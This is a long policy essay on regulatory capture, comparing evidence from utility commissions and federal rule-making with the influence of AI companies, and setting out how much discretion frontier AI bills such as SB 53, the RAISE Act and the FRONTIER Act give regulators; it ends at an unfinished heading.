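Statistical studies of many states avoid the problem of choosing cases because they were scandals. They mostly compare commissions with broadly similar powers over prices, to test whether the way commissioners get and keep their jobs changes the result.

Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, argue that voters choose a governor on schools, taxes, crime and many other issues, and few choose on electricity prices. A governor can therefore appoint commissioners who suit the utilities without losing much support. Where voters elect the commissioners directly, prices are the main issue, and a candidate gains by siding with consumers. Using data on American states over several decades, they found that states with elected commissioners had policies more favourable to consumers. But few states switch methods, so the comparison is largely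 between different states, and whatever led a state to elect its regulators might also have kept its prices low.

*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver 2009) tested the idea that regulators are lenient to avoid complaints. A commission that opens a rate review to lower prices can expect the utility to protest, whereas households seldom notice that they are paying too much. Commissioners who will soon need another job should care most about such criticism. Leaver matched state commissions with the utilities they regulated and found that longer terms of office were associated with more rate reviews and lower household bills. A simple theory of capture predicts the opposite, because a longer term gives the utility more time to win a commissioner over. The findings therefore favour fear of criticism over capture as an explanation of leniency in these commissions.

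Low prices are not always good for consumers. In *Dynamic Natural Monopoly Regulation*, Lim and Yurukoglu (2018) modelled a problem much like the one ComEd described. Once a utility has built a power line, it cannot take its money back out, so a commission can please customers by cutting the return on it. Utilities foresee this and invest too little, which leads to more power cuts. Lim and Yurukoglu estimated that utilities would invest more if commissions could commit to their promises. They also found that regulators in more conservative political environments allowed higher returns, which reduced the underinvestment. But utilities in those places lost more electricity between the power station and the customer, which suggests that regulators monitored them less closely.

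A later commission cannot easily abandon a formula written into law, and this is a better justification for formula rates than protecting a utility's profits. But a formula still weakens the utility's incentive to economise. Illinois moved from setting rates by judgment to using a formula and back, but we cannot separate the formula's effect from everything else that changed at the time by studying one state.

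These studies suggest that when commissioners have similar discretion, how they are chosen, how long they serve and the politics around them can matter a great deal. None of the three compares these effects with the effect of reducing discretion, so they cannot show which matters more. A utility can also influence selection and tenure. Ohio's governor must choose commissioners from a list drawn up by a nominating council, which is meant to keep out unsuitable candidates, but Randazzo got the most votes from the council. Leaver's findings favour longer terms, but these would also protect a commissioner whom a company helped to choose.

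## Who shapes the text of rules, including AI rules

ComEd and FirstEnergy sought favourable laws with payments that investigators later traced. But most industry influence over the text of rules is legal, and in the United States some of it leaves a public record. Under notice-and-comment rule-making, a federal agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from anyone, and consider them before it issues the final version. Most agencies post the proposals and comments online, so researchers can compare what companies asked for with what they got.

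### What comment records show

Early studies found little sign that businesses had more influence than other commenters, according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). Later studies with more data found that they did. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) and related work by Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had a disproportionate influence on final rules.

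Agencies also reject much of what they read. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy.

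A count of citations can therefore mislead. Suppose an agency cites business comments 90 times and changes the text after 20 of them, and cites consumer groups 30 times and changes the text after 10. Businesses get three times as many citations but only twice as many changes, so consumer groups succeed more often per citation.

Even when an agency changes a proposed rule after a company comments on it, the change is weak evidence of capture. The comment may have pointed out a real mistake, or the agency may have planned the change anyway. In a survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Businesses may thus do well partly because they can afford to supply useful information. Comparing the proposal with the final rule also misses any influence a company had before the proposal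 appeared. A company that had already persuaded the drafters would have nothing left to ask for, and would seem to have had no influence.

### Comments on AI rules

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses "information capture" to describe how companies gain control over a rule by submitting more technical material than anyone else can handle. AI seems a likely field for it. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it in 40 federal dockets, the public files for proposed rules and requests for information. All 40 were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance.

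The dockets held 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals, and also dropped near-identical letters from organised campaigns. Of the 2,664 comments left, 709 came from businesses, the largest group. A language model extracted the sources that each comment cited. It scored between 0.81 and 0.86 out of 1 for citations when tested against comments that the researchers had marked by hand.

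In comments of equal length submitted to the agencies, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Companies mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual companies did, which suggests that companies leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

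Many commenters cited their own work, and businesses were not unusual in doing so. Thirty-eight organisations accounted for 55 percent of these self-citations, including 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and nine universities. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38 percent for universities, though the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

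Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone do not look like a means of information capture. Their data support this for the kind of capture Wagner describes, but citations measure only how much outside evidence a comment refers to. A company with unpublished test results on its own model may have little to cite and still know more than everyone else. The researchers also could not test whether the comments changed anything, because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. They note that industry has a large advantage in other channels, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress.

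### Interviews about the less visible channels

Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied those other channels in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with current and former congressional staff, academics, and researchers at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI models at the time. The interviewer showed each person a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently.

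| Channel | Interviews that named it | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 of 17 | Arguing that regulation would cost America an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and trade associations |
| Influence over academia | 10 | Funding researchers who also depend on companies' computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
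| Status | 7 | Dismissing experts outside the industry as outdated |

Business comments may contain few citations because a company can gain from an agency's ignorance by keeping quiet, as in the entry on managing information. A former congressional staffer described a different tactic, in which companies steer the discussion into technical details that they know far better than the officials do. This resembles the capture by sophistication that Hakenes and Schnabel modelled.

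Most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that industry would secure weak rules or none, which is closer to Carpenter and Moss's corrosive capture than to Stigler's thesis. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them said that barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs billions of dollars.

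The interviews record what a small group of people believed before any law on general-purpose AI was in force. The researchers found interviewees partly through referrals, and the prepared list may have prompted some answers. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, though preventing harm came up in all but two interviews. Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to say what the public interest requires, and these experts would have given different answers from one another.

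### Counting capture in news reports

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a much broader view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listing 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as the revolving door), market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a set they had collected themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025.

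The articles contained 249 instances, and only 11 articles had none. The most common mechanisms outside public debate were disregarding existing laws (17 percent) and misinterpreting them (14 percent). About half of the articles also contained an argument that served to justify the industry's influence, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

These figures depend heavily on judgment. Two researchers labeled each article separately, and their labels matched exactly for only 21 of the 100 articles. For 35 articles they had no label in common. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped any labels they could not agree on. The choice of articles also mattered. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the team had collected but in 3 percent of the Reuters sample.

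Birhane and colleagues say they do not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their categories are also broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition, since they include breaking copyright law and exaggerating what a product can do. A company that breaks copyright law has harmed somebody, but it has not steered regulation unless it also persuaded officials to tolerate the breach. The study is much more useful as a list of places to look for capture than as evidence that AI policy has moved away from the public interest.

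### Staff who move between AI companies and government

Evidence on the revolving door in AI consists mostly of individual cases. Birhane and colleagues found ten cases in the articles they reviewed, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, the official held a stake in a company while in public office.

In the best-known case, Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that he then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. In the US, a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left for a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

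Interviewees disagreed about how much such moves matter. Some expected more of them once AI rules took effect, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote the rules. Companies also pay for some technical posts inside government. One interviewee thought that extra expertise in congressional offices makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely, which could mean either better laws or weaker ones.

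A handful of prominent cases cannot show how often officials move, or whether those who do were lenient beforehand. The patent and SEC studies could test for leniency because they drew on thousands of decisions or hundreds of cases. AI regulators have made too few decisions for a similar test.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets general duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice spells out how they can meet them. The European Commission published the final version in July 2025. According to the Commission, 13 independent experts, rather than the companies, wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 participants, including model developers, small firms, academics, safety researchers, copyright holders and civil society groups.

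Critics put more weight on what happened between drafts. Birhane and colleagues write that the code became weaker at each stage, until protections for human rights were optional. They also cite the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which obtained documents on earlier lobbying over the AI Act. The group concludes that years of pressure led to lighter safety obligations and exemptions for some of the companies' main products. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said that 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023 were with industry.

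The two accounts are compatible. Independent experts can write every word of a text and still give ground to the participants who lobby hardest. Favours aside, the drafters also had a reason to accommodate companies, because signing the code is voluntary and a code that no developer signed would have achieved little. Meta refused to sign the final version anyway. To call the result capture, critics would have to show, with evidence beyond the number of meetings, that the companies sought the weaker human rights provisions and that the drafters would otherwise have kept the stronger ones.

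### Anthropic's draft bill

A company can also write the first draft of a law itself. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm had to exceed $1 billion in damage, or 50 people dead or seriously injured, and had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

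Even then, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court. The court would have decided every question without deferring to the department and would have had to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. No other agency could have suspended a model, and the bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Outside evaluators would have checked the models, but the department could not have set standards for them or defined a safe model, and only Congress could have tightened the rules.

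Safety advocates objected within days. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the bill did not tell courts to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Gujarat's factory auditors had faced much the same pressure. Hashim judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, but stronger on companies' security and on AI systems that do AI research.

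An Anthropic spokesperson initially said that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026)). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, then gave a longer answer, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's existing proposals as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic hoped to see in law. He said that Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws, which he called "not precise enough", and that the damage thresholds came from California law and probably needed another look. He argued that the power to block models is so large that it needs protection against abuse, but accepted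 that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses it.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. In December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than Cimino. He admitted that the company should not have presented the text as if it were a finished bill and that its limits on state laws were too broad, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He now wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed, and he supports mandatory testing and powers to delay or block dangerous models.

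The draft never became law, so it cannot count as capture, but it shows that a company with a reputation for supporting regulation can propose rules that would restrict a regulator's discretion. The company's motive is debatable. Hashim attributes the draft to the company's wish to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. The public may also prefer rules because it fears arbitrary officials, and recent events at the FDA give that fear some support. But the draft's provisions would also have protected a developer whose model was dangerous.

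The thresholds show how a bargain over one law can spread to others. Mowshowitz notes that they were always a compromise between safety advocates who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher. Once California had adopted them, Anthropic could put them in a federal draft as an existing standard.

### How far influence over the text defeats the purpose of rules

Binding officials to a text does not remove industry influence, as defenders of discretion point out. Businesses get more changes from agencies than other groups do, and a company can supply a bill before the public knows that anyone is writing one. This weakens the case for rules, but it does not show that discretion would be safer. Without a rule, the same firm could lobby the official who decides each case, usually with fewer people watching.

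Publicity seems to make a large difference. Anthropic promised changes within days of its draft's publication, but until then only the company and a few congressional offices had seen it. Notice-and-comment procedure forces agencies to publish their proposals, which gives opponents a chance to respond. A company that shows a bill to legislators in private faces no similar requirement. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* lists binding rules for contacts between government and companies among the remedies that Birhane's team draws from campaigns against other industries. Such rules would restrict officials while they write requirements, but would not determine how much discretion they have later.

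The damage also depends on whether the text sets a minimum or a maximum. In the earlier example of the chemical plants, lobbying could weaken a minimum but never raise the average loss above its level under full discretion, which was 0.040 for a regulator who is always too lax by 0.2. Suppose instead that industry persuades the legislature to set a maximum, so that the regulator may never be stricter than 0.5. The regulator's choices stay the same for plants whose right value is 0.7 or less. For the rest, the maximum makes a regulator who is already too lax even laxer, and the average loss across all plants rises to 0.067.

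If a regulator is too strict by 0.2, a ceiling of 0.8 lowers the loss from 0.040 to 0.029, the same reduction the best floor gives when the regulator is too lenient by 0.2. Anthropic's argument about abuse of power amounts to a claim that future officials may be too strict, or strict with the wrong companies. Its critics think that officials facing a richer and better-informed industry are more likely to be too lenient. If the critics are right, overriding stricter state laws and stopping the department from raising its own standards would do more harm than a weak minimum requirement.

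The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that the largest technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He adds that agencies often avoid revising rules because the rulemaking procedure has become slow and legally risky, and turn instead to informal guidance and enforcement, which the public finds harder to follow. The procedure that exposes industry influence therefore also makes the effects of that influence harder to correct. Dickinson would rely mostly on general law, such as negligence and fraud law, which no single industry wrote. That approach is weakest for the largest harms, because a company that cannot pay for the damage has less reason to prevent it.

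## How much discretion frontier AI laws and bills give regulators

Anthropic's draft bill would have let the government block a model only after persuading a court that disaster was close. Other frontier AI laws and bills range from giving officials no say over a model's release to letting them refuse it. Many rely on a safety framework that each company writes for itself, setting out which dangers it tests its models for and what results would lead it to add safeguards or hold a model back. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on laws that make companies publish and follow such frameworks.

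### Seven designs compared

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but adds an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The EU's AI Act imposes more duties. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office (Schuett, Anderljung et al., *From Principles to Rules*, 2024).

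President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that asks developers to give the government early access to powerful models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) puts the access period at up to 30 days. An earlier draft of the order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

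Members of Congress have made three main proposals, none of which is law. The Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, after working on it with the Democrat Lori Trahan. Three House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, and Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The table's details on the MONITOR Act, and some on the SAFE AI Act, come from *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December article in Transformer, which covers AI policy.

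| | Writing requirements | Inspecting firms | Deciding on release | Punishing breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company, on topics listed in the law | The company, with incident reports to the state | The company | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The company, on topics listed in the law | The company, with incident reports to the state | The company | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
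| EU AI Act | General duties in the law, details in a voluntary code | The company, though the AI Office may run its own evaluation | The company, but the European Commission may restrict or withdraw a model where "necessary and appropriate" | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| 2026 executive order | The National Security Agency (NSA), through classified benchmarks | The government, if the company agrees | The company | None |
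| FRONTIER Act (July text) | A Commerce Department official sets minimum requirements, and the company writes its framework | A yearly outside audit, plus a licensed private verifier for the largest developers | The company, unless the Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Government evaluations | The government, which must approve an advanced model first | Release without approval would be illegal |
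| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Company frameworks under federal requirements | Government evaluators inside companies | The company, unless officials use an emergency power | Civil penalties, and liability for harm to third parties |

In California and New York, the company has most of the discretion at the first three stages, and officials have it mainly at the last, when the attorney general decides whether to sue. Under the MONITOR Act, officials would decide on each release, which is the arrangement closest to the FDA's.

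The FRONTIER Act sets unusually detailed limits on the power to block models. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary may issue a 45-day provisional order based on a preliminary determination. A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it with a new finding. Each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Unlike Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act lets the government act before it has to defend its decision.

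The proposals also differ on whether states may set stricter rules. The July text would stop states from imposing their own duties on frontier safety disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an earlier Obernolte–Trahan draft the best federal framework so far, but thought its override of state laws made it harmful on balance. Transformer reports that Trahan's later revision leaves stronger state laws alone but sets no binding federal safety standards. Representative Sara Jacobs said the SAFE AI Act would be "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A federal floor limits the damage if federal officials turn out to be too lenient, because states can still act.

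### Release decisions without published criteria

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a July 2026 piece for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) complained that nobody outside government knew what made a model too dangerous to release. His main example was Anthropic's Claude Fable. After Anthropic widened access to the model, the White House imposed export controls barring foreign nationals from using it, even inside the United States. Anthropic said it could not enforce this and shut the model down for weeks. The model returned with tighter safeguards after private negotiations. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. Londoño calls the result a "licensing system in disguise" and thinks it may be worse than an FDA for AI, which would at least have to give public reasons and allow appeals.

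The order's terms support part of this complaint. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the NSA runs the benchmarks and they are classified, so outsiders cannot compare a decision with the standard behind it. There is a case for some secrecy, because a published test of hacking ability would show developers what to train for. But the government could publish the level of capability that causes concern, and the steps it would take at that level, without publishing the test questions.

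The order also disclaims any power to create licences or permits, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes. The White House maintained that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Both statements are compatible with the export controls on Fable, which came from a separate power that the order did not limit. Regulators can therefore have plenty of discretion under one law even when an official document gives them none.

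Londoño's claim that companies which refuse testing will face retaliation has weaker support. By his own account, Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that the model was safe. If so, the episode shows that cooperation did not protect the company, which is a different problem. A formal process might not end the secrecy either. The FDA has a detailed process, but for most of its history it did not publish its rejection letters.

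Unpublished criteria always make capture harder to detect. They also make it easier in one respect, because a company that negotiates privately can ask for terms that its competitors never see. Companies may also try to get regulators to use their discretion against competitors. Axios reports that Amazon had flagged a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, the type of vulnerability that led to the export controls on the model. Nothing suggests that Amazon's report was dishonest, but officials had no agreed scale for judging how serious such a weakness was. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that a scale might have prevented the controls.

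The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons and would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would close much of the gap Londoño describes. An administration could still justify an export control on other grounds, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

### A deadline after which the model ships

OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, published in June 2026, would make testing mandatory but give officials little power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, would test the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but could not block a model. If it missed a legal deadline because it was short of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

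In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examined the proposal clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She notes that the requirement is weakest when CAISI is busiest and describes its failure mode as "automatic permission".

An agency with enough staff for the year's work can still miss deadlines. Suppose CAISI has two teams, each evaluation takes one team 25 days, and the deadline is 30 days. The teams could complete about 29 evaluations a year, many more than they need. But if four developers submit models in the same week, the teams finish two evaluations on day 25 and the other two on day 50. The last two models can ship on day 30, only five days into their evaluations. Such a week is quite likely because developers often release models close together to keep up with each other.

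The deadline also gives companies a reason to lobby for a smaller CAISI budget. If a missed deadline allows release, cutting the budget has the same effect as weakening the requirement, and few voters follow the budget of a technical office. A company could also answer questions slowly until the deadline passed, unless the deadline were paused while CAISI waited for answers.

Under the opposite default, no model could ship until officials had finished evaluating it, so a slow or hostile evaluator could hold up a release without giving a reason, as Punjab's purchasing monitors did with routine supplies. OpenAI's design avoids giving one official a veto, which Khan accepts as a legitimate aim. Instead of automatic release, she suggests a time-limited extension. An overloaded agency would then have to ask for more time, which would make the overload visible, but it could not delay a release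 indefinitely.

FDA deadlines are a loose parallel. If the agency misses one, the drug stays off the market. Under OpenAI's proposal, officials would not approve models, so they would have less reason to rush, but a late warning would reach the public after the model's release.

The FRONTIER Act also lets developers release models without approval, and an emergency order lapses unless the Secretary renews it. The difference is that the Secretary can stop a model at any time, including one the company uses only internally.

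### Rules that rest on a company's own framework and measurements

A law that fines a company for breaking its own framework is less rule-bound than it looks, because the company writes the rule. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the developer chooses the risk thresholds, assesses whether each model crosses them, and reviews the results to decide whether to release it. The developer must review the framework every year but has to update it only if it thinks an update is appropriate. After making a significant change, it has 30 days to publish a justification.

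Holding companies to frameworks they write themselves can penalise precision. Suppose one company promises to withhold a model if it completes a particular hacking test, and another promises to take "appropriate measures" when risks are serious. Only the first company can clearly break its promise. If its lawyers notice this, the next version of its framework will be vaguer. An outside auditor who checks compliance will not catch the problem, because the auditor compares the company's conduct with the company's own framework.

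The bill has two partial remedies. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could rule out empty promises. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

The verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. That decision would depend heavily on uncertain estimates. For example, a model might be worth $20 billion to its users but have some chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected damage is $1 billion and the model passes easily, but at 1 in 40 the expected damage is $25 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently tell those two probabilities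 apart with confidence, and much of the evidence will come from the developer.

Khan worries most about measurement. OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI work with developers, using figures they supply, to develop methods for measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. She argues that whoever defines the measure decides what counts as dangerous, and that this influence would outlast any particular statute. She would keep companies involved, since they have most of the expertise, but would publish the methods, have outsiders validate them and give the public body the final say over the text.

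AI companies under framework laws are in a position close to that of banks that used their own risk models, but in one way they have more freedom. A bank under Basel II made its own estimate of default but had to put it into a fixed formula, while an AI company can choose both what to measure and what level matters. Regulators could also check the German banks' estimates against the loans that later went bad. There is no comparable record for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a developer could be too optimistic for years without anyone being able to prove it.

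Company frameworks can, however, adjust to a new danger faster than a statute, and publishing them lets researchers and competitors see which firms promise least. Khan thinks Congress could enact the transparency rules faster than any other part of OpenAI's plan, because templates already exist. She would also require standard contents and a confidential, unredacted copy for the regulator, since a company could otherwise withhold almost anything as a trade secret.

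### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues make the fullest case for giving AI regulators wide discretion at first. They contrast a principle, such as a duty to make AI systems "safe and secure", with a rule that tells developers which test to run and how. Rules are easier to enforce and give firms more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. Each requirement can fall anywhere between the two.

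They recommend that policymakers begin mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties watch closely how companies apply them, and urgently build up regulators' capacity. Requirements should then probably become more specific. The argument depends on seven assumptions:

- Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and changing quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
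- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and access to information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- Frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues say that a heavier use of rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

If companies have reasons to mislead regulators and regulators know little (the fourth and fifth assumptions), a broad principle makes capture by sophistication more likely, because the company gets to explain why its practice satisfies the principle. Close supervision is meant to prevent this, but it requires expertise that regulators do not yet have. Companies that do well under loose principles may also resist the later move to rules, or supply their current practices as the text of those rules.

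The best reply is that a regulator who knows too little to judge a safety case also knows too little to write a good rule. If it wrote rules early, the process would involve the same companies and the same gap in knowledge, and any mistake would bind everyone. Judging an existing practice is easier than inventing one. The bank evidence gives this some support, since examiners' judgments contained information that the accounts lacked, and moderate limits on those judgments would have improved them. In Martimort's model, secret bargains become easier as officials and firms get to know each other, which is a reason to tighten the rules over time.

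Schuett and colleagues accept that some requirements can be fixed from the start, and doing so would make the plan safer. Incident reporting is a good candidate because a regulator can learn that a model has been stolen without fully understanding the model. A legislature could also make the plan safer by setting a deadline for the regulator to either replace a principle with a rule or publicly explain why it has not. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this by requiring a yearly review of the minimum requirements.

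### The case against a central regulator

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues against making a single government agency responsible for governing frontier AI. He considers such an agency "suboptimal for reasons of both practicality and political economy" and unlikely to adapt quickly enough. He proposes instead that the government authorise and oversee several private bodies. A developer could choose to join one, meet its standards and receive protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models.

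This plan's appeal as a safeguard against capture is that a mistake or a corrupt bargain at one body would not bind the whole industry. A captured national regulator would have no competitor, and developers could not leave it. Ball also wants different approaches to compete, rather than settling on the right one beforehand. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, makes a similar point about the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he says that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

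Competition between supervisors can lower standards, however, because firms may choose the most accommodating one. Countrywide's change of regulator before the financial crisis is an example. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but they depend on the government being able to tell a good private body from a lax one. The government office making that judgement would need much of the expertise that Ball doubts a central regulator could have, and companies would have a reason to influence it.

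One of Ball's own observations also weakens his case. He notes that only a few firms build frontier systems, so the law can keep track of them without a huge increase in government capacity. Khan argues from the same fact that, with about five frontier developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves, perhaps sooner and more independently than a new private industry could.

Ball could answer that the number of firms matters less than the pace of change, and that a private body can pay market salaries and drop an outdated test overnight, which an agency usually cannot do. His plan is also voluntary, so a developer that stays outside keeps its ordinary liability. But the threat of liability gives a solvent company a reason to be careful even when its supervisor is lenient, and Ball would remove part of that threat by protecting certified developers from lawsuits.

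The FRONTIER Act combines elements of both positions. Its verifiers are private and may compete, as Ball wants, but the largest developers must use one, and a government official grants and revokes the licences.

### Thresholds that go out of date

Many laws cover only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. Ball argues that such thresholds soon catch ordinary models from small firms, because the frontier moves up. They can also miss new kinds of model. Early thresholds did not account for reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from further training after the first large run.

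The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later training. The Under Secretary may change this threshold and must take account of efficiency gains when choosing the level that best covers dangerous models. As efficiency improves, developers need less computation to reach the same ability, so the threshold may need to fall, but the bill only allows the Under Secretary to raise it.

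Ball put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about 400 percent a year. If that means five times as efficient, a model that needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would need only 4 × 10²⁵ a year later. The second model could do the same things but would fall outside the law, and a regulator who saw this happen could only ask Congress for an amendment.

The Under Secretary can therefore use this power to cover fewer companies but not more, which gives industry lobbyists something to ask for and safety groups nothing. In the terms of the chemical plant example, it works like a ceiling on strictness. The EU's law sets a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations, and lets the Commission raise or lower it and designate particular models below it.

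Ball proposes regulating companies instead, because a company changes less often than its models. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach by basing its heavier duties on a company's revenue and spending. But those duties apply only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above the computation threshold. A firm that spent $10 billion on models trained with just under 10²⁶ operations would have none of those duties.

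### Money, staff and access

Discretion is useful only if officials can understand what they are judging. According to Axios, CAISI's operating budget is $15 million, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do the work assigned to it in the administration's AI plan. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that less than 1 percent of people with AI doctorates go into government and that CAISI had been "sidelined".

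More money would help CAISI less than one might expect. Khan estimates that an early draft of the Obernolte–Trahan bill implied about $100 million a year for the agency. Testing a finished model is fairly cheap compared with training one, so the main cost is specialists, whom AI companies can pay far more. OpenAI suggested special hiring powers, like those the government used for its semiconductor programme. Khan notes that these speed up hiring but do not close the pay gap.

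She also thinks a revolving door is almost unavoidable, since hardly anyone outside the leading companies has the necessary experience. OpenAI's proposal encourages temporary jobs in government but does not mention cooling-off periods or rules on when officials must recuse themselves. An evaluator on a two-year posting would usually know which of about five companies might hire them next.

The executive order depends on companies agreeing to share their models, which gives regulators a reason not to offend them. The FRONTIER Act would instead give private verifiers a right to unredacted material at any time. Government testers' advantage over private ones is classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. But other agencies hold that knowledge, and Khan points out that CAISI's staff would need security clearances and a working channel for the data before they could use it.

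### Vague powers after Loper Bright

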